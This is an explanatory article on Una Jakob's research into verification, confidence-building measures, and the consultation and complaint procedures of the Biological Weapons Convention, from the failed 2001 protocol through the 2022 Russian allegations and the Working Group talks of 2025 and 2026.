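# Una Jakob on verification and compliance under the Biological Weapons Convention

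## Why the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system

Una Jakob is a political scientist at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF) who works on the control of biological and chemical weapons. According to PRIF's *Dr Una Jakob*, she joined the institute in 2002, received her doctorate from Goethe University Frankfurt in 2018, and heads the institute's research group on these weapons. She previously published as Una Becker and Una Becker-Jakob.

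Much of her work concerns the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a treaty concluded in 1972 and in force since 1975. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or pass on biological agents and toxins as weapons, or the means of delivering them. The text does not explicitly ban use, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 already covered, but the members affirmed in 1996 that the BWC rules out use as well. Kiribati became the 189th member in May 2025, which left eight states outside, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), part of Richard Guthrie's series of daily reports from the BWC meetings in Geneva. The members have shared a small secretariat since 2006, but they have no inspectors and no organisation like the one that oversees the ban on chemical weapons.

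The BWC has no verification system partly because biological agents and equipment also have peaceful uses. The convention bans any agent or equipment intended for hostile use, rather than listing forbidden items, a rule known as the general purpose criterion. Becker-Jakob (2011), in *Notions of Justice in the Biological Weapons Control Regime*, points out that this keeps the ban valid whatever science produces next. But an inspector who finds a dangerous pathogen, or a tank for growing it, has not yet found a breach. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, similarly notes that the equipment and processes used to make a medicine can also make a weapon, and an observer cannot immediately tell which is being made. Fluegel adds that some BWC experts increasingly believe true verification may be impossible.

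Jakob's early report *Impulse für das Biowaffenregime* ("Impulses for the bioweapons regime"; Becker, Müller and Wunderlich 2005) distinguishes verification from the wider process of handling breaches. On the three researchers' account, verification serves first to let states demonstrate that they are keeping the treaty, and second to detect signs that a state is not. The harder work comes after such signs appear, when someone has to assess the findings, technically and politically, and decide how serious the breach is. The accused state should then get a chance to correct the breach under set conditions, and if it does not, the other states must choose a response. The researchers call this whole procedure a compliance mechanism and consider verification a part of it but not its core. Without a credible procedure, they warn, members lose confidence in the treaty, and some may come to see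 breaking it as their only protection against a rival's breach.

The distinction somewhat weakens the objection from dual use. Ambiguous laboratories might well defeat verification if it had to prove guilt or innocence by itself, but imperfect verification can still be useful if it only has to provide evidence for an orderly procedure for weighing doubts. Much then depends on who does the weighing, and much of the dispute among BWC members has been about this.

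### The protocol draft of 2001

The members came closest to a full compliance mechanism at the turn of the century. Several discoveries had pushed them towards it. Suspicions that the Soviet Union had violated the BWC proved correct in 1992, and offensive programmes came to light in South Africa, a member, and in Iraq, which had signed but not yet joined. Negotiators were also giving other treaties of the period, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, elaborate verification systems. In 1994 the BWC members created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol. After almost seven years of talks, the group's chair presented a compromise text in 2001, which Becker and colleagues describe in detail.

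The system started from declarations, in which each state would report its relevant facilities and activities. A new organisation, built like its chemical counterpart, would run it, with a conference of all members, an executive council and a technical secretariat. To make sure that declarations were complete and correct, the draft provided for visits of three types:

- Transparency visits would go to facilities chosen at random. They would confirm what the state had declared and deter it from using a declared site as cover for forbidden work.
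- Assistance visits would be voluntary and would help a state meet its obligations. A state could also use one to demonstrate its good faith, for instance while others were questioning its declaration.
- Clarification visits would address specific questions about a declaration. The draft extended them to facilities that a state should have declared but had not, which some negotiators opposed.

States could first discuss a doubtful declaration bilaterally. During a visit, the host could limit access to protect national security and confidential information.

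The draft provided a stronger instrument, an investigation, for serious doubts. Any member could request one by submitting sufficient information to the organisation's director-general, who, if satisfied, would pass the request to the executive council. A facility investigation, confined to the site of a suspected breach, would go ahead only if a simple majority of the council voted for it. A field investigation, into a suspected attack or a suspicious outbreak of disease, would start automatically unless enough council members voted against it. The number of votes needed to stop a field investigation depended on whether the event had happened on the requesting state's territory or another state's. The draft thus made facility investigations harder to start than field investigations, presumably because inspecting a laboratory could expose more secrets and because the traces of an outbreak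 fade quickly.

Serious breaches would go to the conference of members, which could recommend collective measures against the offender or suspend its rights under the treaty. The case could also go to the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The draft therefore covered both halves of the 2005 distinction. Declarations and visits were the means of verification, and the council and the conference decided how to respond to a suspicion. Becker and colleagues thought the draft flawed but still the best solution available. They worked out an interim mechanism under the UN Secretary-General only because they saw no prospect of the protocol's adoption.

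### How the negotiations ended

Hardly anyone was satisfied with the chair's text. European Union members and other Western states wanted more intrusive inspections. Some members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing countries, objected to the provisions on export controls and declarations, or questioned the draft as a whole. Even so, states seemed close to agreeing to use the text as the basis for a final round of negotiations. In July 2001, however, the US government rejected both the draft and the entire approach of adding a legally binding verification instrument to the BWC.

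According to Becker and colleagues, the US government said that the protocol could not strengthen the BWC and would endanger American security and industrial interests. In their own view, the government did not believe that anyone could verify the treaty, feared for the trade secrets of its pharmaceutical industry, and wanted to keep outsiders from looking into its biodefence programme. They write that the programme often operated at the limit of what is permitted or beyond it, and that it could have exposed the United States to accusations of breach.

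Doubts about verification and worries about trade secrets are close to the reasons the government itself gave. No government would publicly give the reason about biodefence, but the 2005 report states it as fact. Writing alone six years later, Becker-Jakob was more careful, noting only that some US research of the George W. Bush years had drawn criticism for "hovering on the brink of legality".

According to the 2005 report, the United States was not solely responsible for the failure. Other states were hiding behind Washington and would have delayed or even prevented adoption themselves. Becker-Jakob developed the point in 2011, arguing that the uncompromising US position let several governments safely express support for measures they had earlier been reluctant to accept. Verification became a priority, at least in speeches, for political opponents of the United States and the West, among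 them Russia, Cuba, Iran, India and Pakistan. Western governments that still wanted a binding system kept quiet to avoid alienating the US further. This account is plausible but difficult to test, because the US refusal meant that no other government had to accept or reject a finished protocol. Her best evidence, which is indirect, is that the states that kept calling for verification made no concrete proposals for it.

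Guthrie recalls in CBW Events that a number of delegates wanted the Ad Hoc Group to carry on without the United States, but it could not because it worked by consensus. At the review conference later in 2001, a last-minute US proposal about the group's future caused such a dispute that the members adjourned for a year to avoid complete failure. In 2002 they settled for annual meetings with a mandate to discuss a fixed list of topics, most of them about how each state implements the treaty at home.

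### What members think the treaty owes them

None of the parties to these disputes contested the ban on biological weapons itself. In her 2011 paper, Becker-Jakob looks for the source of the disputes in different ideas of what a fair treaty would give its members. She examined 75 statements by 17 states at review conferences between 1980 and 2006, searching for about 50 signal terms, such as "non-discriminatory" and "impartiality", to find passages in which a state made a claim of justice. She defines such a claim as an actor's conviction that it is entitled to something, rather than a mere desire for it. The entitlement can concern the distribution of goods, the fairness of a procedure, or the chance to shape what is discussed.

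One long-running dispute among members concerns two articles of the treaty. Article III obliges them to prevent the spread of biological weapons, while Article X obliges them to promote the exchange of biological technology for peaceful purposes. These obligations conflict because the technology is dual-use, so a shipment of equipment may serve a vaccine plant or a weapons programme. Western states tend to regard security as the treaty's true purpose, though they rarely say so in official statements. Non-aligned states insist that the treaty is a "composite whole" and that its promises of cooperation carry equal weight.

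For years the argument centred on the Australia Group, in which some 40 mainly Western states coordinate their export controls. Its members regard these controls as a way to implement Article III, while developing countries have denounced them as discriminatory and a violation of Article X. Export controls were therefore bound to divide the Ad Hoc Group, and the dispute continued after the group's work ended. At the 2006 review conference, a plan to improve national implementation of the BWC failed because the non-aligned states would accept it only together with a matching plan for Article X.

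Becker-Jakob notes an oddity in claims to peaceful technology under the BWC. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states give up a weapon that a few may keep for the time being, and they can claim peaceful technology in return. The BWC forbids the weapon to everyone, so it offers no comparable ground for compensation. The claims under the BWC rest on the wording of Article X and on a broader sense of being entitled to development.

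The other dispute is about compliance. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Smaller and non-aligned states objected early on that this favoured the permanent members and their allies. Western states shared the complaint, and Sweden and Canada raised it at the first review conference in 1980. A further grievance after 2001 was that one powerful member had ended the protocol talks and largely set the agenda for what replaced them, although the forum formally works by consensus.

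These findings may be limited because the method identifies what states claim, and claims of justice may be sincere, tactical or both. Becker-Jakob acknowledges that calls for "non-discriminatory" verification may have become habitual. She also acknowledges that insisting on Article X helps hold together a very diverse group of states and gives them a weapon in disputes such as the one between Iran and the United States. Whatever the motive, negotiators who propose inspections but offer nothing on cooperation are likely to face the demand for Article X sooner or later.

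### From the 2022 review conference to December 2026

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention held their review conference in Geneva in November and December 2022, after the pandemic had twice delayed it and while Russia was at war in Ukraine. Jakob (2023), in *B-Waffen-Übereinkommen*, reports that the members could not agree on a joint assessment of the treaty, mainly because of Russia's allegations that Ukraine and the United States were conducting illegal bioweapons activities. They did agree to set up a Working Group on seven topics, including compliance and verification, and asked it to finish, ideally, before the end of 2025. They also asked it to prepare two permanent mechanisms, one for cooperation under Article X and one for reviewing advances in science and technology.

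Jakob rated this a moderate success given the low expectations. Members were officially discussing verification for the first time since 2001, and she saw a willingness across regions to abandon dogmatic positions. She thought progress was more attainable than it had been for many years, but warned that individual states could always block it under the consensus rule.

Later events have supported the warning more than the optimism. Late in 2024, according to CBW Events, Russia halted a widely supported plan to adopt the two mechanisms at a special conference in 2025. In December 2025, after five days of work on the chair's 29-page draft report, delegates had reached only the top of page 21. They had provisionally agreed on about half the text, on the understanding that nothing was agreed until everything was. Guthrie observed that Russia had spoken more often than any other delegation, and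 could not tell whether it cared about the quality of the text or was trying to use up the time. Iran kept reviving points that no other delegation supported. The following Monday, Russia's procedural objections cut the annual meeting of member states from three planned days to one day of formalities.

Even full agreement on the draft would not have produced a verification system. The draft proposed another body, an open-ended working group, to develop compliance and verification measures, possibly including legally binding ones. Delegates had not settled when the group would start or how outside experts might take part. They also disagreed over a suggestion that it focus on what the treaty forbids, such as acquiring biological weapons, rather than on what it requires members to do.

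On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel called this a meaningful shift in rhetoric from a country that had long resisted such proposals, and noted that Russia quickly called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel also thought that AI would certainly not solve the verification problem, but urged BWC members to use the political opening the speech had created before it closed.

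The US government did little to follow up. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a blog post by a long-standing observer of the BWC meetings, points out that the passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech and that the US government published no paper to explain it. The US delegation didn't submit one to the Working Group in December either. At a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state responsible for arms control, listed ways AI might help, including flagging worrying research and filling in the annual reports that members exchange as confidence-building measures (CBMs). He said AI might possibly support verification one day, and closed by calling for new thinking about verification. Guthrie viewed the event slightly more favourably, taking the presence of such a senior official as a sign of political attention.

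In CBW Events' *The Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), Guthrie had already raised the practical concerns that a shared system trained on classified information might leak it, and that states might not trust conclusions nobody could trace to their source. The 2005 distinction suggests that even if such a tool helped to find signs of a breach, members would still have to agree on who judges those signs and what happens next. In a November 2025 policy paper, China restated its preference for the older route, a legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism.

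By the end of its February 2026 session, the Working Group had used 50 of its 60 allotted days, according to CBW Events. In August, delegates made measurable progress on the science and technology mechanism, but controls on transfers of biological materials and technology remained deeply contested, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). The same dispute, over Articles III and X, divided the Ad Hoc Group a quarter of a century earlier. CBW Events reports that the facilitator for compliance and verification told the August session that the two remaining challenges were what the proposed new group would discuss and whether any resulting arrangements could be legally binding.

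The last five days of negotiation began on 7 December 2026. In a video message that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted that the BWC still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that he also warned that AI and advances in biotechnology were making biology's destructive capability more accessible, and urged delegates to agree on their report within the week. The draft report still included a path towards stronger compliance and verification. Any recommendations would next need adoption by the 2027 review conference, which also decides by consensus. A binding system would take longer. According to CBW Events, delegates pointed out in December 2025 that even if negotiations on a legal instrument began at once,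 a new BWC organisation would need a decade or more to become operational.

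## The annual exchange of information between member states

Since 1987, BWC members have exchanged annual reports on laboratories, disease outbreaks and other matters that could make other states suspicious. These confidence-building measures (CBMs) resemble the declarations planned in the 2001 protocol, but nobody checks them, and states have made only a political commitment to submit them, not a legal one.

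The review conference of 1986 introduced CBMs to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", as CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) recalls, and to improve cooperation in peaceful biology. Experts worked out the procedure in 1987. Members added three forms in 1991 and made small changes in 2011, when they deleted form D. They have not altered the forms since, according to a United Nations (2025) transcript of a briefing by the Implementation Support Unit, the treaty's small secretariat. Becker and colleagues list the subjects of the original seven forms:

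| Form | What the state reports | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| A | Laboratories of the highest safety level; since 1991 also biodefence research programmes | 1986 |
| B | Outbreaks of disease | 1986 |
| C | Encouragement of publications relevant to the treaty | 1986 |
| D | Promotion of contacts between scientists | 1986 (deleted 2011) |
| E | National legislation | 1991 |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes | 1991 |
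| G | Vaccine production plants | 1991 |

### From the form to the reader

Each return covers the previous calendar year and is due by 15 April. The state fills in the six remaining forms and a cover sheet, in any of the six official UN languages. Returns originally went to the UN's disarmament department, which forwarded them to the other members. The support unit now does this work.

Each state decides whether the BWC Implementation Support Unit may publish its return or must keep it behind a password for other members. In August 2025, 35 per cent of that year's returns were public, or about 36 out of 102. The unit's web page *CBM Report Submissions* lists the states that have reported, whether or not their returns are public.

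A state that reports nothing gets notices from the unit and general appeals from review conferences and the UN General Assembly, but faces no penalty. CBMs also include no procedure for dealing with a false return. The unit reminded members in August 2025 that CBMs are not a tool for assessing compliance. A member that doubts another's return has to pursue the matter itself, if necessary through the treaty's provisions for consultation and complaint.

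Returns may be false or incomplete. Russia told the August 2025 session that it had taken part every year since 1987, so its earliest returns came from the Soviet Union, which was then running an illegal weapons programme.

Even an honest return on form G can disclose little. Suppose a state has two vaccine plants, one making measles vaccine and the other making cattle vaccine. On the form, the state gives the name and location of the measles vaccine plant and the diseases its vaccines cover. A foreign official can compare the entry with those of earlier years and notice if the plant has changed its products. The state leaves out the cattle vaccine plant because the form covers only vaccines for people, although both plants may use similar equipment to grow microbes. Russia has proposed extending the form to animal vaccines. Even with that change, the official could not tell from the form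 whether either plant had made anything besides vaccine.

Form A raises a harder problem because it covers biodefence research, which may look much like weapons research. Becker (2007), in *Licht am Ende des Tunnels?* ("Light at the end of the tunnel?"), argues that outsiders can recognise the purpose of such research only if states are very transparent about it, which they were not. She warns that the risk of biological rearmament could grow if states distrust another's defensive programme or use distrust as a pretext. Russia wants states to report military biological work they do in other countries too, and complains that states with such activities disclose nothing about them in their CBMs. The proposal is politically charged, given Russia's allegations about American activities in Ukraine, but the present forms do lack a separate section on such work.

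### Who reports and who reads

In 2005 Becker and colleagues criticised the system because too few states took part and nobody could check what they declared. They thought that low participation had discredited CBMs as a way of promoting compliance.

Participation has since improved. CBW Events records a minor peak in 2016, a dip in 2017, then a steady rise to 106 returns in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024. By mid-August 2025 the support unit had received 102, 14 more than at the same point a year earlier, and it expected another record. Between 2020 and August 2025 the number of members that had never reported fell from 62 to 35, while the number meeting the April deadline rose from 39 to 67.

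Still, 113 returns come from only about three-fifths of the 189 current members. Only 63 states, about a third of the members, submitted a return every year in the six years to 2025. Becker and colleagues saw much of the value of CBMs in making regular patterns of activity visible, so that something unusual would stand out, but only these 63 states supply an unbroken recent series in which to look for such patterns.

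Few officials seem to read other states' returns. At a workshop in late 2024, the support unit polled the national contact points, the officials who handle BWC matters for their governments. Of the roughly 60 who answered, out of some 90 participants, 29 per cent said they never read other states' returns, 30 per cent hardly did, 34 per cent sometimes did, and 7 per cent regularly did. The unit cautioned that the group was not necessarily representative. People who attend a BWC workshop are probably more interested in CBMs than most officials, so overall readership may well be lower.

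Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC Confidence Building Measures*, still find low participation and doubts about whether returns are complete and accurate. They also find a lack of analysis and restricted access to many returns. More returns will not fix these last two problems, so the 2005 diagnosis, though sound, seems to have paid too little attention to what governments do with returns once they have them.

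### What Jakob proposed, and when

Becker and colleagues separated steps that states could take at once from those that would need a better political climate. In the short term, they argued, members should at least reaffirm that they are politically bound to report. Members should also widen the mandate of the UN's disarmament department so that it could handle the returns more effectively, and agree on voluntary visits based on states' declarations. The researchers called these steps modest but feasible. In the long term, they wanted CBMs to become legally binding, ideally as part of a compliance protocol. They also hoped that better returns would give a future UN expert unit a basis for its work.

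The visits were the only short-term step that addressed the lack of checks. Visitors to a declared laboratory could compare what they saw with what the host had written. But the host chooses whether to invite anyone and presumably what to show them, so a state hiding a programme would not offer the relevant site.

After the 2006 review conference, Becker judged that members had not substantially improved transparency measures such as CBMs. They had tacitly agreed to leave verification out of the negotiations, which helped the conference succeed but did not remedy the treaty's weakness as an instrument of arms control. She expected no collective action on CBMs before the next review conference in 2011. Until then, interested states could each look for ways to improve their reporting and create more transparency, and members could discuss CBMs through the treaty's consultation procedure.

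Her longer-term view had also changed. Two years after she and her co-authors had called the protocol the best solution, she wrote that returning to it would be neither feasible nor desirable, and that states would need to discuss compliance and verification afresh, with new approaches. In her report on the 2011 review conference, she called for short-term action and a strategic dialogue. She still wanted immediate practical improvements, but no longer assumed that they would eventually feed into the protocol of 2001. The Working Group, which she welcomed, comes closest to such a dialogue.

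### How much members have adopted

Members came closest to following the advice on a UN mandate when they created the support unit in 2006. The unit collects and distributes returns, maintains the electronic platform, publishes statistics and helps states to report, but it does not assess what the returns contain. At the August 2025 session, Switzerland described the unit's reporting as purely statistical and asked for a qualitative element to help members track trends and difficulties.

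Member states have not settled the status of their political commitment to submit annual returns. According to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025), delegates were still debating in August 2025 whether returns were voluntary or politically binding, and some wanted them to be mandatory and public. No member is legally obliged to submit one. Some states have carried out voluntary transparency exercises involving visits. Switzerland considers these to have proved their value, but members have not agreed on a common scheme linking visits to returns.

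The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the chair circulated that October, goes somewhat further. It recommends a training programme for states that need help with their returns, an assistance network of experts nominated by members, and an electronic platform that is easier to use. States in difficulty could begin with partial returns and work towards complete ones. The support unit would also compile factual information from the returns, which might help members identify trends. That would be a step towards the analysis that Shearer and colleagues find lacking, although Iran insisted in August that the compilation not draw on open sources.

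The draft also provides for a process, open to any interested member, to discuss revisions to the forms and additional CBMs. It would start at the 2027 review conference, and members would then review the system every five years. Ireland supported regular reviews, pointing out that 14 years had passed since the last revision. Iran thought a new process unnecessary.

The chair's earlier text contained no specific proposal on voluntary transparency measures, such as visits and peer reviews, in which a state opens its implementation of the treaty to experts from other states. Switzerland objected to the omission in August. The October draft encouraged states to undertake such activities at their own expense and proposed an online platform to collect the lessons. This is a weaker version of the 2005 idea of voluntary visits, because the draft does not link the activities to particular entries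 in a return.

Negotiators spent much of 2026 debating how to mention proposals that states had already made. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports strong opposition in February to listing proposals on voluntary transparency. Some delegations replied that the text should list proposals on both CBMs and transparency, or on neither. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that Russia pressed in August for language that would keep existing CBM proposals under consideration, including its own on overseas military laboratories.

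Peru's delegate, who was facilitating the talks, then proposed a compromise that referred to one CBM proposal and to the transparency exercises a few countries had suggested, according to the United Nations transcript of the morning meeting on 21 August. The United States and Iran asked for more time. In the afternoon Australia also hesitated, saying that a small delegation could not follow every parallel negotiation, but it soon withdrew its reservation and the meeting accepted the text, according to the United Nations transcript of that session. This completed provisional agreement on the section about CBMs and transparency.

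### The case against relying on CBMs

Declarations without checks can create false confidence, and the Soviet returns show that a state can take part every year while concealing what matters most. Defenders of the system usually reply that nobody should treat a return as proof of compliance, and Russia, Iran, Switzerland and the support unit agree on this. CBW Events adds that preparing a return is useful domestically, because a government has to find out which relevant activities are taking place under its jurisdiction and ministries that rarely speak to each other have to cooperate. These are good reasons to keep the system, but they do not show that it creates justified confidence between rivals. To create that confidence, governments would have to read the returns and have some way of following up what puzzles them. Discussing returns collectively would be an easy first step, and 77 per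 cent of those who answered the 2024 poll saw value in it.

Reporting also burdens small states. A third of the officials polled spent more than two weeks on their country's return, and about half said they needed guidance or significant help. Some contact points have no legal authority to demand information from other parts of their government. In response, the support unit has held 55 training events since 2022 for participants from 145 member states. It attributes the rise in returns largely to this outreach.

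The Working Group's proposals would extend such help, but funding is a problem. Voluntary contributions have paid for most of the outreach, and the unit warned that the gains could be reversed if those contributions stopped. It suggested funding the work partly from members' regular dues. Iran preferred online training and voluntary funding. Simplifying the forms would reduce the work of completing them, but, as CBW Events notes, less detailed returns may also be less useful to readers. Partial returns seem better for newcomers, provided that states later complete them.

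The most political objection is that governments may accept CBMs and voluntary visits in place of verification. Some members think voluntary transparency measures distract from negotiating formal ones, while others see them as a way to test ideas for a future system. The October draft is worded to satisfy both groups, stating that voluntary activities do not replace verification but could inform discussions about it. Switzerland went further in August 2025, arguing that stronger CBMs and progress towards verification reinforce each other, and that some CBMs might later become legally binding declarations. Panama suggested that CBM returns could also help show where on-site inspections were needed.

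This is close to the long-term remedy of 2005, and it is the better argument about how to design a system. Inspectors would need declarations to check, and states that already report every year would find it easier to make them. It does not remove the suspicion about motives, because a government that opposes verification can support every CBM proposal in the draft without moving closer to accepting inspections. But refusing to improve CBMs would not bring inspections closer either, and Switzerland pointed out that members did not yet know whether they would develop verification measures or how long that would take.

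## Consultation and complaint under Articles V and VI

A member that doubts another's annual return can turn to Article V of the BWC, which commits members to consult each other, or to Article VI, which lets them complain to the UN Security Council. In the half-century since the treaty entered into force, members have held two formal consultative meetings, one on Cuba's accusations against the United States and one on Russia's against Ukraine and the United States. Only Russia has lodged a complaint with the Council.

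### How consultation works

Under Article V, members "undertake to consult one another and to cooperate in solving any problems" over the treaty's aims or application. They may also use "appropriate international procedures" within the United Nations, which the article does not specify. In *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention confronting false allegations and disinformation* (2023), Jean Pascal Zanders traces the wording to the 1971 Seabed Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons from the ocean floor. The BWC's negotiators borrowed its language on consultation but left out its passage on verification. Zanders has advised the Belgian and EU delegations at BWC meetings since 2009.

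The first serious test of these provisions followed an anthrax outbreak that killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. The United States suspected an accident at a military laboratory and asked the Soviet Union for an explanation in March 1980, during the treaty's first review conference. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States had no means under the treaty of checking that answer, and President Boris Yeltsin did not acknowledge until 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

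The 1980 conference agreed on the idea of a consultative meeting of experts, and the conferences of 1986 and 1991 developed it into a procedure. A worried state can begin with private talks or diplomatic notes, which it need not report. It can also request clarification through one of the treaty's three depositaries, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Members have repeatedly affirmed that an accused state should give a specific and timely reply. An accuser not satisfied with the reply can call a formal consultative meeting, open to all members and to states that have signed but not ratified.

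The meeting can hear both sides and request specialised help through the UN. But it reaches conclusions by consensus, and both the accuser and the accused take part, so the accused can block a finding of guilt and the accuser can block an acquittal. Jozef Goldblat, an expert in international law, foresaw the difficulty in 1972. Zanders recalls that Goldblat called direct consultation redundant between friendly states and inoperative between hostile ones.

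### Cuba's accusation of 1997

In December 1996 the Cuban authorities discovered an infestation of *Thrips palmi*, an insect that damages crops. They linked it to a US anti-narcotics aircraft that had crossed the island with permission on 21 October, on its way from Florida to Grand Cayman, and had released a cloud that looked like smoke. Cuba asked for an explanation on 26 December, rejected the one it received in February, and then informed several UN bodies. In May the US State Department dismissed the accusation as "deliberate disinformation", and on 30 June Cuba invoked Article V.

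Members met from 25 to 27 August 1997 under a British chair. Cuba and the United States presented their cases on the first day, with limited time for each. Several other delegations doubted that they could reach a conclusion immediately, so the meeting gave members another month to submit observations, including those of their technical experts, and twelve states did. On 15 December the chair reported that it had "not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion", partly because of the technical complexity and the passage of time. He added that the case showed the need for an effective protocol, which the Ad Hoc Group was then negotiating.

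Cuba had asked for a mechanism to investigate its suspicions. The United States opposed this, arguing that it had already supplied the facts. Neither side took the matter further, although Zanders notes that Cuba could have tried other UN procedures and the United States could have sought an independent DNA analysis of the insects. He thinks more time or expertise would not have changed the outcome, since any conclusion needed the agreement of both governments. He is probably right about the meeting itself, but it came ten months after the flight, and an early independent investigation might have given the other members firmer evidence to judge by.

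### How a complaint works

Under Article VI, any member of the treaty that "finds" another in breach may complain to the Security Council, without first consulting the accused state. The complaint should include "all possible evidence confirming its validity" and ask the Council to consider it. The Council "may" then investigate. If it does, all members of the treaty must cooperate, and the Council must inform them of the results. Neither the treaty nor any review conference has specified who would carry out an investigation, or how.

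Zanders points to an imbalance in this wording, which requires the complaining state to be certain but leaves the Council free to do nothing. The demand for evidence is also awkward, because a state may need an inspection to obtain the evidence that would justify one. The negotiators had planned a companion resolution in which the Council would declare its readiness to act and rule out the veto, but they dropped it.

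A complaint under Article VI is subject to the UN Security Council's ordinary rules. A resolution needs nine of the 15 votes, and permanent members can veto decisions on matters of substance. The Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation of Sverdlovsk, and the United States could have vetoed an investigation of one of Cuba's claims. Once a complaint goes to the Council, the BWC's members no longer control the matter, and the treaty has no procedure for returning it to them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, the treaty's own organisation must deal with a complaint and can refer a grave case to the Council.

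### Russia's allegations of 2022

After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States began paying to secure former weapons sites and to give weapons scientists civilian work. In 2005 the US defence department and Ukraine's health ministry agreed to cooperate to prevent the spread of dangerous pathogens and expertise. According to Zanders, Russia's campaign against such projects probably began in Georgia in 2008 and reached Ukraine by about 2013. In early February 2022 Russia and China jointly declared that biological activities by the United States and its allies raised serious concerns about compliance.

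Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February. On 6 March it alleged that Ukraine had been hurriedly destroying traces of a military biological programme financed by the US defence department. According to Zanders, Ukrainian scientists were following advice from the World Health Organization to destroy pathogens, in case an attack or untrained soldiers released them. Russia also circulated documents that it called classified and said it had captured in Ukrainian laboratories. Many had been available for years on the websites of the US embassy in Kyiv and of a science centre that funded the research. The United States had also reported its foreign projects to BWC members.

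On 22 March Jakob and seven co-authors rejected the allegations on PRIF's blog. Filippa Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, quotes their statement that Russia was "exploiting the complex nature of biological research and biotechnology for its disinformation purposes". Their argument rests on the dual-use problem. Public health laboratories keep dangerous pathogens for diagnosis, and a list of samples can easily alarm people who do not know the work. The project records support the eight experts, since they were published on an embassy website and governments do not usually publicise secret weapons programmes. DW's *No evidence of biological weapons in Ukraine* (2022) reports that experts familiar with the Ukrainian laboratories also called the accusations groundless.

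The Security Council discussed the claims on 11 March, 18 March and 13 May. The UN's disarmament office told the Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, but that the office had neither the mandate nor the means to investigate. Russia replied that the office was relying on Ukraine's CBM returns, which it could not verify.

Russia appears not to have consulted either accused government directly until 13 June, when it sent the United States a diplomatic note asking for a reply within ten days. The US government answered on the tenth day that the attached documents were "unreadable or virtually unreadable". It asked for legible copies and promised a response within 30 days of receiving them. Russia refused, and on 29 June it requested a formal consultative meeting.

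### The consultative meeting

Members met under a Hungarian chair from 5 to 9 September, after a short procedural session in August. Russia concentrated on four matters:

- a US patent that it said could have uses in biological warfare;
- the pathogen collections in Ukrainian laboratories, which it said had little to do with the diseases common in Ukraine;
- a Turkish drone with equipment that could spray more than 20 litres of aerosol;
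- American defence funding for the laboratories.

Ukraine and the United States answered with statements and technical presentations. Just before the meeting, they and eight other states, including Georgia, Iraq, Jordan and the Philippines, had issued a joint statement on how such cooperation benefits public health. Zanders reports that Russia kept raising new issues while the two governments were answering the ones it had given notice of. On the first day, other delegates discovered that Russia was already collecting signatures for a statement deploring the outcome.

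Of the 185 members at the time, 89 attended, as did Syria, a signatory. Lentzos sorted the 90 delegations by their written statements:

| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Alleged a breach | Russia |
| Did not allege a breach, but backed Russia's use of the procedure and thought it had left questions to answer | 8, including China, Cuba, Iran and Syria |
| Rejected the allegations | 42, in addition to Ukraine and the United States |
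| Took no side, but supported the treaty and its consultation procedure | 12, including Chile and South Africa |
| Made no public statement | 25, including Iraq, Jordan and Saudi Arabia |

The meeting ended without an agreed conclusion. The head of the Russian delegation said that most of Russia's claims had "gone unanswered". He wanted consultations to continue and the coming review conference to consider their results. He also called for the use of every instrument in the treaty, including Article VI, to investigate alleged violations by Ukraine and the United States. Seven states joined Russia in a closing statement that questions remained unresolved. Iran was sympathetic but did not sign it.

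### The complaint and the vote

Russia lodged its complaint with the Security Council on 24 October 2022. Its dossier of about 310 pages contained the same information that it had given the consultative meeting. Russia also submitted a draft resolution to set up a commission of inquiry made up of the Council's 15 members, including Russia and the United States but not Ukraine. The commission would have had to report by 30 November. Mexico objected that nobody could realistically set up such a body and produce a report in 28 days. Lentzos notes that the draft did not explain how the commission would work or who would chair it.

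When the Council voted on 2 November, China and Russia supported the resolution, and France, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed it. All ten non-permanent members abstained. China argued that the questions Russia had raised in September still lacked full answers and that an investigation was a legitimate next step, but it did not endorse the allegations.

Lentzos concludes that 13 of the 15 Security Council members thought the allegations lacked evidence. This may read too much into the abstentions, since Gabon, which abstained, had called for an investigation a few days earlier. Zanders found that the ten abstaining members had agreed on their position in advance to avoid appearing divided, and that they ranged from open critics of Russia to states with other interests to protect. Several members also worried about setting a precedent for investigations under Article VI without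 an agreed procedure.

The vote also left open whether the resolution was procedural, in which case no permanent member could have vetoed it. The Trench's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research* argues that the Council treated it as procedural. The Council's president attributed the resolution's failure to a lack of the required votes rather than to a permanent member's veto. But a resolution with two votes in favour fails under either rule, so the announcement proves little. Zanders later reported that at least one permanent member's lawyers considered the matter substantive. If the procedural view prevailed, nine votes would be enough to create such a commission, even against the wishes of an accused permanent member.

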